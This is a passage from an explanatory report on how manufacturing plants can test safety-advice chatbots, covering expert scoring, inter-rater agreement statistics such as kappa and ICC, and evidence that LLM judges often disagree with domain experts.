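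Such methods still miss many faults. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared automatic warning signs with expert labels, and the signs caught only 22% to 44% of the known faults, though there were only nine. Experts should also read some questions that every model gets right. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test of 380 questions, experts rechecked the 20 that the fewest models answered correctly and 20 that all of them did. Of these 40, they marked 2 for removal and 19 for revision. If a plant has a few hundred questions, a second expert can check them all, starting with those at severity levels 4 and 5.

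Repaired questions also need a human check. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) reports that when language models rewrote flawed questions from a general test of truthfulness, an automated checker found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions. The checker also makes mistakes, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### Holding questions back and recording versions

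Developers improve a chatbot by testing it, changing it and testing it again. After enough rounds with the same questions, the chatbot fits those questions, and its score no longer shows how well it would answer new ones. The plant should therefore keep some questions, perhaps a third, from the developers and save them for a final test. Questions that rely on the same passage should go in the same group, because otherwise the developers will have tuned the chatbot on material that the final test covers.

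The Miami team tried 24 configurations on the 60 robot questions, chose the most accurate and reported its accuracy on those same questions. This favours lucky configurations and tends to inflate the reported accuracy. If all 24 had a true accuracy of 80% and their errors were independent, the highest score on 60 questions would be about 90% on average. Real configurations tend to fail on the same questions, so the inflation was probably smaller, but testing the chosen configuration on questions not used to select it would have removed the inflation.

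Questions can also leak into the data used to train a language model. The Miami set is public, which lets others check and reuse it, but later models may have seen the answers. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, looks for copies of questions online. It flagged 38% of the questions in ARC, a school science test, as contaminated, though a copy online does not prove that a given model trained on it. Wang and colleagues looked for signs of memorising in the models' free-text answers. On average, 0.09% of the short word sequences in an answer also appeared in the source passage, compared with 9.6% for the gold answers. This makes word-for-word copying unlikely, but a model could still have learned the content in other words. Questions from a plant's own logs are safer, provided nobody posts them or pastes them into a public chatbot.

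Finally, each gold answer should cite the edition of the document it is based on. Singh and colleagues give the edition of the lathe and mill manuals but not of the robot manual. If a stopping procedure changes and the plant updates neither the chatbot's documents nor the test set, the chatbot's outdated advice will match the outdated gold answer, and the test will not detect the error. A list of the questions that rely on each passage would show the experts which answers to recheck after each revision.

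The test set also needs a version number. Hamilton and colleagues report 51 questions for the Miami mill, while the earlier paper reports 42, and they do not explain the difference. Anyone comparing scores from the two studies would first have to find out whether the chatbots were tested on the same questions.

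## Having experts score the answers

Experts must judge the chatbot's answers to the test questions, and the best way to do this depends on what the plant wants to decide.

### Four forms of scoring

The expert can score each answer on a numerical scale, often from 1 to 5. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 studies in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* and reported that researchers in medicine use such scales for most qualities, including relevance, completeness and clarity. A scale suits matters of degree, such as whether a new version of the chatbot explains faults more clearly than the old one.

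Each point on the scale needs a written meaning, or one expert's 3 will be another's 4. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five clinicians to score 252 chatbot answers about diabetic kidney disease. On their accuracy scale, 2 meant important errors or major omissions, and 4 meant largely accurate with minor imprecision. Even with clear definitions, a chatbot can score well overall and still give unsafe answers. ChatGPT's median accuracy score was 4.8 out of 5, but the clinicians classed 3 of its 42 answers as potentially unsafe.

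A yes/no criterion covers something narrower, such as whether the answer names the right setting. The plant can compare the share of yes answers directly with a pass mark such as 95% correct. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026), 31 clinicians checked summaries of 30 hospital letters against 94 such criteria. Clinicians who judged some content faulty also had to say whether information was missing, irrelevant or invented. Missing information accounted for 15.6% of all content judgements and invented information for 3.1%.

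The criteria have to be precise. The clinicians in that study agreed least about medication, partly because they interpreted the instruction "show temporary medication" differently. Experts at a moulding plant would have the same trouble with the question "Does the answer give suitable settings?"

In a blind side-by-side comparison, the expert sees two answers to the same question without knowing which system wrote which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. This works well for choosing between two versions of a chatbot, because experts can often see a difference they would struggle to score. But the better of two answers may still be dangerous, so a side-by-side comparison can't show whether a chatbot meets a pass mark.

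The fourth form is error marking by severity, in which the expert marks each error and rates the harm it could cause. A plant needs these ratings to apply a limit on severe errors. No published industrial studies seem to use this form, so the closest examples come from medicine. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* (Gu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers 300 answers about nerve pain caused by diabetes. Reviewers could call an answer unsafe only if they could name a specific, plausible way it could cause harm, such as delayed care or misuse of a medicine. Vague or overconfident wording was not enough.

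This rule would suit a plant because it stops raters from marking an answer as dangerous when they merely dislike it. Five reviewers applied it with high agreement, and 28 answers were classed as unsafe. Two of the investigators then jointly graded these as minor, moderate or major, so the study can't show whether experts working separately would assign the same grades.

A plant will probably need more than one form of scoring. For the moulding assistant, experts could check every answer against yes/no criteria and rate the severity of each error. They could compare answers side by side only when the plant is choosing between versions of the assistant.

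### The MYCIN evaluation of 1979

Researchers faced these problems long before language models existed. MYCIN, a medical expert system built on knowledge collected from specialists, advised doctors on which antibiotics to prescribe. In an early evaluation on blood infections, the specialists evaluating it knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the best treatment. The developers found the results hard to interpret.

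They therefore ran a blind evaluation on meningitis, which Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) published as *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*. An edited reprint, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, describes the procedure. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended a treatment for every case, working from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received counted as a tenth recommendation.

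Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 recommendations, which the team had put into a standard format and a random order. The judges did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer. For each case, they wrote their own recommendation before rating the others as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable.

| Source of the recommendation | Ratings of acceptable or equivalent (out of 80) | Cases in which most judges accepted it (out of 10) |
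|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 |
| Five Stanford specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 |

The judges accepted 65% of MYCIN's recommendations and a smaller share of those from leading specialists. Without that comparison, MYCIN's score would have looked like a failure. In one case MYCIN recommended penicillin, and four judges had independently chosen the same. The other four wanted a second drug as well and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

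The results support the claim that MYCIN performed about as well as specialists on these cases, but not that it performed better. It received 52 favourable ratings, while the best Stanford specialist received 50. The paper's statistical test rejects the hypothesis that all ten prescribers were equally good, but the student's low score could account for much of that result. Ten patients are also too few to represent meningitis in general, and the judges would probably have agreed more on routine cases.

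A plant can copy the most useful part of this design by mixing its own engineers' answers in with the chatbot's. If experts accept only 90% of the answers their senior colleagues write, a chatbot is unlikely to reach a pass mark of 95%, and the plant should find out whether its criteria are unclear or its engineers really disagree. It should resolve any disagreement about a safety question whether or not it releases the chatbot.

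### Choosing and training the raters

Raters need to know the particular machines and hazards, since general technical experience may not be enough. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance test, gave questions to nine people with limited exposure to the specialist equipment. All nine got the same 12 questions wrong, although the people who wrote the underlying rules had labelled these entry-level. Some of the questions may have been faulty, but 26 of 29 language models answered one of them correctly. People who cannot answer such questions are unlikely to notice when a chatbot gets them wrong.

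Experts from different fields may also apply different standards. In *PHMForge* (2026), a test of AI systems that predict machine failures, two experts rated the quality of 30 test scenarios and differed by at least two points on 7 of them. The paper attributes some of the differences to the experts' backgrounds, one in aerospace and the other in rotating equipment. A plant can reduce this problem by assigning questions by specialty, so that an electrician rates answers about wiring and a safety engineer rates answers about machine guards.

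Raters should then practise on answers that will not count towards the result. In the kidney study, Yu, Huang and colleagues gave their five clinicians 90 minutes of training and 30 practice answers to five separate questions. The clinicians scored these alone, then met to discuss any answer that some called safe and others unsafe, or whose accuracy scores differed by at least two points. For the moulding assistant, a useful practice answer would be one that is correct but omits the face shield, because raters need to agree in advance how to treat omissions.

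Experts may still disagree after training. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), two experts rated people's skill at resolving conflict and managing projects in conversation, and they agreed only moderately even after several rounds of practice. Technical answers may be easier to agree on than people's skills, but more training will not necessarily fix a vague criterion.

Raters also need time. Deschepper and colleagues gave clinicians a manual, a demonstration and a question-and-answer session, but many still did not mark errors as instructed, so the team could not analyse their notes. One clinician disagreed with the rest noticeably more often, possibly because of delays in starting and finishing the work. A plant that asks engineers to score answers between other jobs would probably have similar problems.

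### Hiding the source and settling disagreements

The organisers should remove anything that reveals which system or person wrote an answer, because a rater who helped to build the chatbot may score it more generously. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 110 chatbot answers to patients' questions about blood vessel disease and surgery. They removed the chatbots' names and some formatting, and shuffled the answers to each question, before two vascular surgeons scored them. They acknowledge that the surgeons may still have recognised a chatbot by its style.

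Each rater should submit all their scores before discussing any of them. Otherwise, the other raters can adopt the most senior person's opinion, and the plant will have several sets of scores that reflect only one person's judgement.

Teams should also decide how to combine scores before scoring starts. In the kidney study, the team averaged the five accuracy scores and classed an answer as unsafe if at least three clinicians said so. In the vascular study, a more senior surgeon decided the final scores. In *PHMForge*, when two experts disagreed, each looked again at the scenario and the other's score. If they still disagreed, they discussed it with a third person. The team then revised or dropped the scenario.

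Averages and majority votes suit ordinary quality scores but can hide severe errors. If four raters give an answer 5 and the fifth gives it 1 after spotting that it sends the operator past an open guard, the average is 4.2. A majority vote would also overrule the fifth rater, who may be the only one who noticed the danger. A single report of a severe error should therefore trigger a review by someone who knows the hazard. The plant should also keep the original scores, because it can't measure disagreement from scores that the raters have already reconciled.

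### Measuring agreement with kappa

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of answers to which two raters give the same score. This share can be high by chance. If two engineers each call a random 90% of answers acceptable, they will agree on about 82%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same overall proportion of scores but assigned them independently. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In this invented example, two engineers judge 100 answers from the moulding assistant.

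| | Engineer B: acceptable | Engineer B: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineer A: acceptable** | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| **Engineer A: unacceptable** | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The engineers agree on 70 + 15 = 85 answers, so p_o is 0.85. By chance, both would say "acceptable" for 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 of the answers and "unacceptable" for 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, so p_e is 0.65. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57.

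On a scale with several points, weighted kappa treats a one-point difference between two raters as less serious than a three-point difference. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can measure agreement among more than two raters.

Papers often describe agreement scores as "fair" or "substantial", but these labels are not much help because papers apply them differently. *DiagnosticIQ* calls a Fleiss' kappa of 0.40 fair, while *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), a study of search in engineering documents, calls the same value moderate.

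Agreement also depends on what the raters are judging. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot that answers students' policy questions, three raters agreed closely on whether answers were grounded in the source documents (an alpha of 0.894) but less on whether the answers were correct (0.687). For *MATRI* (2026), a maternal health assistant, three medical experts reached a weighted kappa of 0.45 on correctness but only 0.14 on the quality of communication. A plant should calculate agreement separately for each criterion, because one overall figure could hide that its experts agree about clarity but disagree about safety.

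### When nearly all the scores are alike

Kappa becomes hard to interpret when almost every answer gets the same score. In the vascular study, two surgeons rated how well each answer followed medical guidelines, from 0 to 2. They gave identical scores to 98.2% of the 110 answers, but the weighted kappa was only 0.491. Their scores for overall quality, on a five-point scale, matched less often (93.6%), but kappa was much higher, at 0.829.

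This is because 107 of the 110 answers ended up with the top guideline score. Zhong and colleagues do not include the table of paired scores in the main text, but the following arrangement reproduces their figures.

| | Surgeon B: score 2 | Surgeon B: score 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Surgeon A: score 2** | 107 | 1 |
| **Surgeon A: score 1** | 1 | 1 |

The observed agreement is 108/110, or 0.982. Since each surgeon gives the top score to 108 answers, the agreement expected by chance is (108/110)² + (2/110)², or 0.964. Kappa is (0.982 − 0.964) / (1 − 0.964), or 0.491 when calculated from the unrounded values. Weighting kappa makes no difference because only two of the three scores appear.

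With so few low scores, a single answer can change kappa a lot. If both surgeons had given a 1 to one of the two disputed answers, kappa would have been about 0.80. If they had disagreed on the one answer that both marked down, kappa would have been slightly below zero. Exact agreement would have stayed between 97% and 99% in either case. This is why the paper's 95% confidence interval for kappa is so wide, from about −0.02 to 1.

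A value of 0.491 does not mean the surgeons were poor raters. Their 98.2% agreement does not prove they were good at finding faults either, because two people who approved every answer would have agreed 100% of the time. In the reconstructed table, the surgeons marked down three answers between them, but both marked down only one of these. A plant would care about how often experts mark down the same answers, and three answers are too few to say much about that.

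The same thing will happen at any plant with a good chatbot, because most of the chatbot's answers will be acceptable. The plant should publish the full table of paired scores along with kappa. It can also insert answers with known errors at random positions in the set and count how many each rater finds. It should exclude the scores on those answers from the chatbot's result.

### What extra raters add

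For numerical scores, researchers often report an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). In the form used here, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the raters. In the kidney study, the ICC for accuracy was 0.647 for one clinician's scores and 0.902 for the average of all five.

The Spearman-Brown formula connects these figures. Suppose that real differences between answers contribute 0.647 of the variation in one clinician's scores, and rater error contributes the other 0.353. Averaging five clinicians leaves the real differences unchanged but divides the variation from independent errors by five, to 0.0706. The reliability of the average is therefore 0.647 / (0.647 + 0.0706), or 0.902. In general, if one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

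r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Number of raters | Reliability of their average accuracy score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.647 |
| 2 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 0.902 |
| 10 | 0.948 |

The values for one and five raters come from the study, and the others follow from the formula. Adding a second rater raises reliability by 0.14, while going from five raters to ten raises it by less than 0.05. For general quality scores, a plant would probably gain more by spending the extra raters' hours on new questions.

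The formula also helps to explain why Deschepper and colleagues report a median kappa of 0.36 between pairs of clinicians but an ICC of 0.945 for the hospital letters. They attribute the gap partly to the large share of yes answers on layout. However, if one clinician's reliability is 0.36, the formula gives 0.946 for the average of 31 clinicians. The ICC probably describes that average, in which case the two figures are consistent. A plant that averaged the scores of two such raters could expect a reliability of only about 0.53.

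Averaging scores removes only the errors that raters make independently. If all five clinicians trained on the same flawed guideline, their average score would be consistent but wrong. A moulding plant runs the same risk if its experts all learned from one veteran setter who never used a face shield. In that case, adding an outside safety engineer could help more than adding a sixth colleague.

### Testing the Miami comparison

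Singh and colleagues, who built the safety-training chatbot in Ohio, used a blind side-by-side choice to pick their final version. Their two best configurations used the same language model, but one searched the documents by keywords and the other by meaning. An LLM judge had marked 52 of 60 answers correct for keyword search and 50 for search by meaning. The team drew ten of the 60 questions at random, and experts compared the two answers to each.

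The abstract mentions ten experts, but the main text mentions eleven, which fits the total of 110 judgements. Seven of the experts came from outside the research team.

| Judgement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search better | 45 | 41% |
| Search by meaning better | 29 | 26% |
| Tie | 36 | 33% |

According to the paper, the expert evaluations "decisively supported" the keyword version, but a sign test suggests weaker support. Without the 36 ties, the evaluations split 45 to 29. The probability that 74 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly, in either direction, is about 0.08, so by the usual standard of 0.05, the result could be chance.

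Even this figure is too favourable, because the test assumes 74 independent judgements and the experts all read the same ten pairs of answers. If the keyword version happened to do much better on two of those questions, most of the eleven experts would prefer it both times. Its total would rise sharply, but this would not show how it does on other questions. A safer test would count each question once, for the version that most experts preferred. The keyword version would then have to win nine of the ten questions to reach the 0.05 standard, since eight wins give a probability of 0.11. Singh and colleagues report only the overall totals, so readers can't run this test.

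The experts' task was also limited to choosing the response closer to the gold answer, which they saw. In the example the paper prints, the gold answer just names the robot's three safety modes. Both chatbots name them correctly and add details about when each mode applies. Those details could matter most to someone standing next to the robot, but closeness to the gold answer is a poor test of them.

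The keyword version could still be a reasonable choice, since it was slightly ahead on both tests and the two versions had about the same cost and response time. But the evidence can't show that it is better, and a side-by-side choice could not have shown that either version was safe enough to use.

The team could have learned more from the same amount of work by assigning only two experts to each pair of answers. Each of the eleven experts would still have compared ten pairs, but the 110 judgements would have covered 55 of the 60 questions.

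## Whether automated scores can replace the experts

A developer who changes a chatbot every week can't ask eleven experts to reread its answers after each change. Software can score hundreds of answers in minutes, which would save a plant's experts a lot of time if its scores matched theirs. In published comparisons, agreement between software and experts ranges from undetectable to as close as the agreement between two experts. Much of this variation comes from how researchers set up the scoring.

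### Counting shared words

Suppose the gold answer is "Close the guard before you start the press", and a chatbot replies, "Start the press before you close the guard." The reply uses the same eight words as the gold answer, but someone who followed it could lose a hand. A correct reply, "Don't run the machine until its gate is shut", shares only the word "the" with the gold answer.

The table shows how these replies would score on three versions of ROUGE. Each score is the share of the gold answer that the reply reproduces.

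| What the metric counts | Dangerous reply | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Single words (ROUGE-1) | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Pairs of neighbouring words (ROUGE-2) | 5 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Longest series of words in the same order, gaps allowed (ROUGE-L) | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Counting pairs and longer series lowers the dangerous reply's score, but it still beats the correct one on every version.

BERTScore is designed to allow for paraphrase. A language model turns each word into an embedding that reflects its context, and the software matches each word in the reply with the most similar word in the gold answer. "Shut" would probably match "close", but opposites such as "raise" and "lower" appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings can also be similar.

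In *Intelligent Manufacturing Support*, Kapoor, Chawla and colleagues (2025) compared these metrics with expert opinion at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. They built two chatbots by giving OpenAI's GPT-4 technology extra documents. The Composites Guide covers composite materials, such as plastics reinforced with carbon fibre. The Equipment Assistant covers an injection moulding machine and a thermoformer, which shapes heated plastic sheet. NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies, generated the test questions and gold answers, which people then checked.

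ROUGE and BERTScore showed no clear difference between the two chatbots and GPT-4o without the documents, but experts scoring the answers from 1 to 5 rated both chatbots higher. The Composites Guide averaged 4.0, compared with 3.23 for GPT-4o on the same subject. On equipment, the Equipment Assistant averaged 4.58 and GPT-4o 4.14.

One question was what matters most in thermoforming apart from sheet quality. The gold answer was proper heating. GPT-4o also named heating, and an expert gave its answer full marks, though it contained only 6 of the gold answer's 18 words.

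The experts also caught fluent but wrong answers. Asked about a button labelled "MCF OVERRIDE", GPT-4o described manual control of the platen (the plate that carries the mould), while the Equipment Assistant described a way to bypass a limit on closing force. Both were wrong, since the button moves a carriage away from the forming station during set-up. In their general comments, the experts noted several critical errors by GPT-4o on safety-related settings and fewer by the Equipment Assistant. A similarity score cannot separate such errors from harmless ones.

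The size of the experts' preference is less certain. Kapoor and colleagues give the number of questions as 63, 100 and 200 in different places, and do not make clear how many experts scored each answer or whether the experts knew which system had written it. But the two thermoforming answers that got full marks from an expert and poor scores from the metrics show that an answer can be correct despite a low overlap score.

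### An LLM judge for the moulding assistant

An LLM judge could do better because it can process the meaning of an answer and not just its words. Lee and colleagues tested this with IM-Chat. They ran it on three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo) and collected each version's answers to 160 questions in English.

Of these, 100 were single-tool tasks. The troubleshooting table, the manual and the numerical tool had 25 questions each, and another 25 needed only general reasoning or perhaps a web search. The other 60 were hybrid tasks that required the numerical tool and either the table, the manual or a web search, with 20 questions for each combination.

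Experts scored the answers for relevance and correctness on a 10-point scale. GPT-4o then judged them on the same scale. Lee and colleagues instructed it to comment briefly on relevance and on accuracy "based on general knowledge", then give one overall rating.

On the single-tool tasks, the experts generally scored the GPT-4o version highest and the GPT-3.5-turbo version lowest. The judge's averages followed a broadly similar pattern, except on the numerical tool's task, where the judge consistently gave low scores but the experts rated the GPT-4o version particularly highly.

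Lee and colleagues then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. A value of 1 means the scores have a perfect linear relationship and rise together, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and a negative value means the judge tended to score lower where the experts scored higher.

| Version of IM-Chat | Correlation between judge and experts | 95% confidence interval, assuming 100 answers |
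|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.14 | −0.33 to 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.35 | 0.16 to 0.51 |

The intervals are not in the paper but follow from the correlations. For the best version of the chatbot, the judge's scores had no detectable correlation with the experts' scores.

The judge agreed less with the experts on the hybrid tasks, which combined the numerical tool with a second source. Experts gave the GPT-4o version 9.2 when that source was the table, 7 when it was the manual and 5.4 when it was a web search. The judge gave it roughly 3 to 4 on all three. The judge gave its highest scores to the GPT-3.5-turbo version, which the experts had rated far below GPT-4o.

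The response times show part of what the judge missed. One run of the numerical tool takes about 37 seconds, but the GPT-3.5-turbo version answered hybrid questions in 33.3 seconds on average. Every hybrid question required the tool, so at most 90% of the answers can have used it. The true share was probably much lower, because the other steps take time too. Lee and colleagues confirm that this version frequently failed to run the tool.

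A developer who relied only on automated figures would have chosen this version. The judge gave it the best scores on the hybrid tasks, and it took half as long as the GPT-4o version and cost about a fifteenth as much per question. A simple log of which tools had run would have revealed the fault without any judge.

### How much the moulding result proves

Lee and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge cannot yet fully replace experts in a field like theirs. The hybrid result supports this for their set-up, but the three correlations are harder to interpret because a correlation also depends on how much the answers differ in quality.

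Suppose that each score equals the answer's true quality plus a random error, and that the errors of the experts and of the judge are independent and both have a variance of 1. If true quality has variance V, the correlation between the two sets of scores is

r = V / (V + 1)

V might be 4 when answers range from terrible to excellent, which gives an r of 0.80. If nearly all the answers are good, V might be 0.25, and r drops to 0.20 even though the judge is just as accurate. Lee and colleagues found the lowest correlation for the best version of the chatbot, as we would expect if its scores were close together.

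Bunching pulls a correlation towards zero but not below it. The negative value for GPT-4o could be chance, but the numerical answers alone could also produce it. In a hypothetical case, the judge and the experts correlate at 0.5 within each kind of task, and scores within each kind have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On average, the experts score numerical answers two points higher than other answers, and the judge scores them five points lower. If a quarter of the answers are numerical, the overall correlation is −0.16. If the experts instead scored numerical answers two points lower, as they might if a weaker model kept failing to run the tool, the correlation would be 0.66 with everything else unchanged.

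These numbers are invented, but they show that one disagreement about one kind of task could produce a negative correlation for GPT-4o and positive ones for the weaker models. Separate correlations for the four kinds of task would show whether this explanation is right. If it is, the judge may have been fairly useful for questions about the manual and useless for machine settings.

It is also unclear who was right about the settings. In the separate check across languages, three of the four sets of settings had a hold time of zero, so the machine would stop pressing on the resin as soon as the mould was full, which a careful reader might question. Lee and colleagues validated the numerical tool separately, but in the comparison with the judge they describe experts scoring answers, not testing the settings on a press. The experts' high scores therefore do not prove that these settings work.

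The paper's text does not report how many experts there were or how closely they agreed. Unreliable expert scores limit how closely any judge can match them. In the kidney disease study, one clinician's accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.647. Even a judge that measured true quality perfectly would correlate with such scores at only √0.647, or about 0.80. Without a similar figure for the moulding experts, readers cannot tell how far the judge fell short of the highest correlation possible.

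Finally, the judge was GPT-4o, and far stronger models have come out since. A current model would probably find more reasoning errors, but it would still lack the plant's own information. For example, the machine manual recommends a mould temperature of 40–60 °C for ABS, a common plastic. If other sources give a different range, even a stronger judge that relies on general knowledge may mark the correct answer wrong.

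Bunched scores cannot explain the judge's error on the hybrid tasks, where it ranked a version that skipped a required tool above one that used it.

### Earlier evidence from dietetics and mental health

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had found related problems before the moulding study, in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group received 25 requests for advice in its field, each with one answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5-turbo, and chose the better answer. GPT-4 also judged the pairs, and in a second run the researchers told it to act as an expert. They later gave the same pairs to ten lay users per field.

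| Who agreed with whom | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Judge with experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Judge with lay users | 80% | 80% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, with lay users | 76% | 76% |

Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so 60% agreement is not much better than guessing. The judge agreed more with people with no training in the subject than with the experts.

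The figures are less precise than they appear. Every figure for the judge is a multiple of 4%, as it would be if each of the 25 questions counted once. In that case, telling the judge to act as an expert changed the result for one question in each field, and the gap between lay users and experts would be four questions in dietetics and five in mental health. Szymanski and colleagues report p < 0.0001 for this gap. Four or five questions out of 25 cannot produce a value that low, so the test presumably counted every participant's choice separately. But those choices concern the same few questions, so the test overstates the evidence.

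The participants' written reasons are more informative than the percentages. Experts rejected answers that could do harm, such as one that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. The judge's explanations often repeated details from the answers and did not flag the errors that worried the experts. The judge also tended to treat longer, more detailed answers as clearer, whereas psychologists sometimes preferred a short answer because too much information could alarm the reader.

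Szymanski and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the judge resembles lay users because developers train language models largely on lay people's preferences. A similar bias would be serious in a plant, where the judge might favour answers that seem good to a new operator but contain a danger that an experienced one would see.

They suggest using LLM judges to eliminate the worst models early, so that experts only have to assess the best ones. This is sensible if the judge can identify the worst models, but on IM-Chat's hybrid tasks it could have eliminated the version the experts liked best. A plant should therefore have experts read some answers from every candidate until it has evidence that the judge's rankings are reliable.

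### A judge beside an official examining committee

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) compares an LLM judge with professional examiners. Three language models took the 2025 entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. They answered 50 multiple-choice questions and wrote a judgment on a set of facts, under the same time limits as human candidates. The exam's official jury then marked their work to its usual standards.

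GPT-4o also marked the written judgments, using eight criteria that the researchers took from the committee's documents. It could award up to 30 points for using the right legal provisions, 30 for analysing the facts, 20 for structure, and 20 for wording and style.

No model passed the written part, and the automated judge's assessments often differed from the committee's. The comparison covers only three models and one case to decide, which is too few texts to give a general rate of agreement. But it shows that taking criteria from official documents is not enough to make an automated judge mark like the people who normally apply those criteria.

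A points scheme can hide a fatal fault, just as average accuracy can. A judgment based on a law that doesn't exist could still score 70 points. Karp and colleagues argue that legal answers must always be correct, not just correct on average. The same applies to a chatbot's advice about machine guards.

Software can mark multiple-choice questions by comparing letters, without a judge, but the scores did little to predict the written result. GPT-4.1 answered 74% of the 2025 multiple-choice questions correctly when it used the researchers' full search system, but still failed the written part. A moulding assistant that picks the right setting from three options might likewise give poor advice when it has to write the answer.

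### Judges that matched the experts

Three studies from outside manufacturing found much better agreement between LLM judges and experts than the studies discussed so far, so LLM judges may be useful in some specialist fields.

*PRBench* (2025) tests language models on professional tasks in law and finance, using criteria that practitioners wrote for each task. The best LLM judges agreed with the experts at a kappa of about 0.60, and the experts agreed with each other at 0.589. By this measure, replacing an expert with one of these judges would have made almost no difference.

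*VERA-MH* (2026) examines how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide, where errors can be fatal. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 among clinicians who rated the same conversations, and 0.81 between the LLM judge and the clinicians' consensus.

The judge's correlation of 0.81 with the consensus is a good result, but it does not show that the judge was better than a clinician. A consensus removes some individual errors, so it is easier to agree with than a single person. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that one clinician's ratings have a reliability of 0.77. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of two clinicians' ratings has a reliability of 0.87. A third clinician of the same standard would then correlate with that average at √(0.77 × 0.87), or about 0.82, which is roughly what the judge achieved.

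*HealthBench* (2025), a test by OpenAI, supports the same conclusion. GPT-4.1 checked answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. OpenAI made both the test and GPT-4.1, so independent confirmation would be useful.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the information available to each judge. The studies measured agreement differently, so figures can be compared only within a row.

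| Study | What the judge had besides the question and answer | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, single-tool tasks | Instructions to score relevance and accuracy | −0.14 to 0.35 | Not given in the text |
| Szymanski and colleagues | A second answer to compare | 60–64% | 72–75% |
| Karp and colleagues | Eight broad criteria | Often diverged | Not compared here |
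| PRBench | Criteria that practitioners wrote for each task | About 0.60 | 0.589 |
| VERA-MH | A rubric developed with clinicians | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The automated judges did best when experts had already decided what a good answer must contain. A criterion such as "Does this answer tell the operator to wear a face shield before purging?" includes the expert's knowledge, so the judge mostly has to check whether the answer contains that instruction. Scoring "Is this answer accurate?" requires the judge to supply the right answer itself.

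In the Polish study, GPT-4o diverged from the committee when marking whole judgments, but it could usually find a specific fact in a text. It extracted single facts from 101 case descriptions, such as whether the contracting authority had received a copy of the appeal. On five of these yes/no questions, it was right in 97% to 100% of cases. Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because one answer can be far more common than the other. For example, only 4% of the appeals were late, so a program that called every appeal on time would have been right 96% of the time.

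A gold answer helps for the same reason, but its faults also affect the judge's scores. In the later Miami study, they led the judge to mark down honest replies.

Numerical output needs different treatment because a judge can't tell from general knowledge or a written criterion whether an injection speed of 20 or 38 will make a good part. Ordinary software can check that each value is within the machine's limits and that the answer repeats the tool's output correctly. A trial on the press, or at least a tested simulation, is then needed to show whether the settings work. Lee and colleagues suggest that a judge may be unable to validate the numerical tool's output without seeing the intermediate steps.

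A more capable judge should help, but these studies don't show how much. The weaker results come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while GPT-4.1 did well on HealthBench but also had better criteria. A fair test would give an old and a new judge the same answers and criteria. The only industrial comparison among these studies, by Lee and colleagues, used an older judge with no reference material, so it provides little evidence about how well a current judge could do with the manual and a good rubric.

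In some studies, the experts disagree with each other so often that matching them may not be much of an achievement. If half the criteria in a test are met, a kappa of 0.60 means that the judge and an expert disagree on one criterion in five. Two experts who reach 0.589 disagree about as often. Neither the judge nor the experts could reliably tell whether a chatbot scores 93% or 95%. The plant would first have to make its criteria clearer, which would probably improve both the judge's scores and the experts'.

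An automated judge's disagreements with experts may partly cancel out in an average, so the judge can be useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot even if it often misjudges individual answers. However, disagreements about severe errors do not cancel out.

### Testing a judge before relying on it

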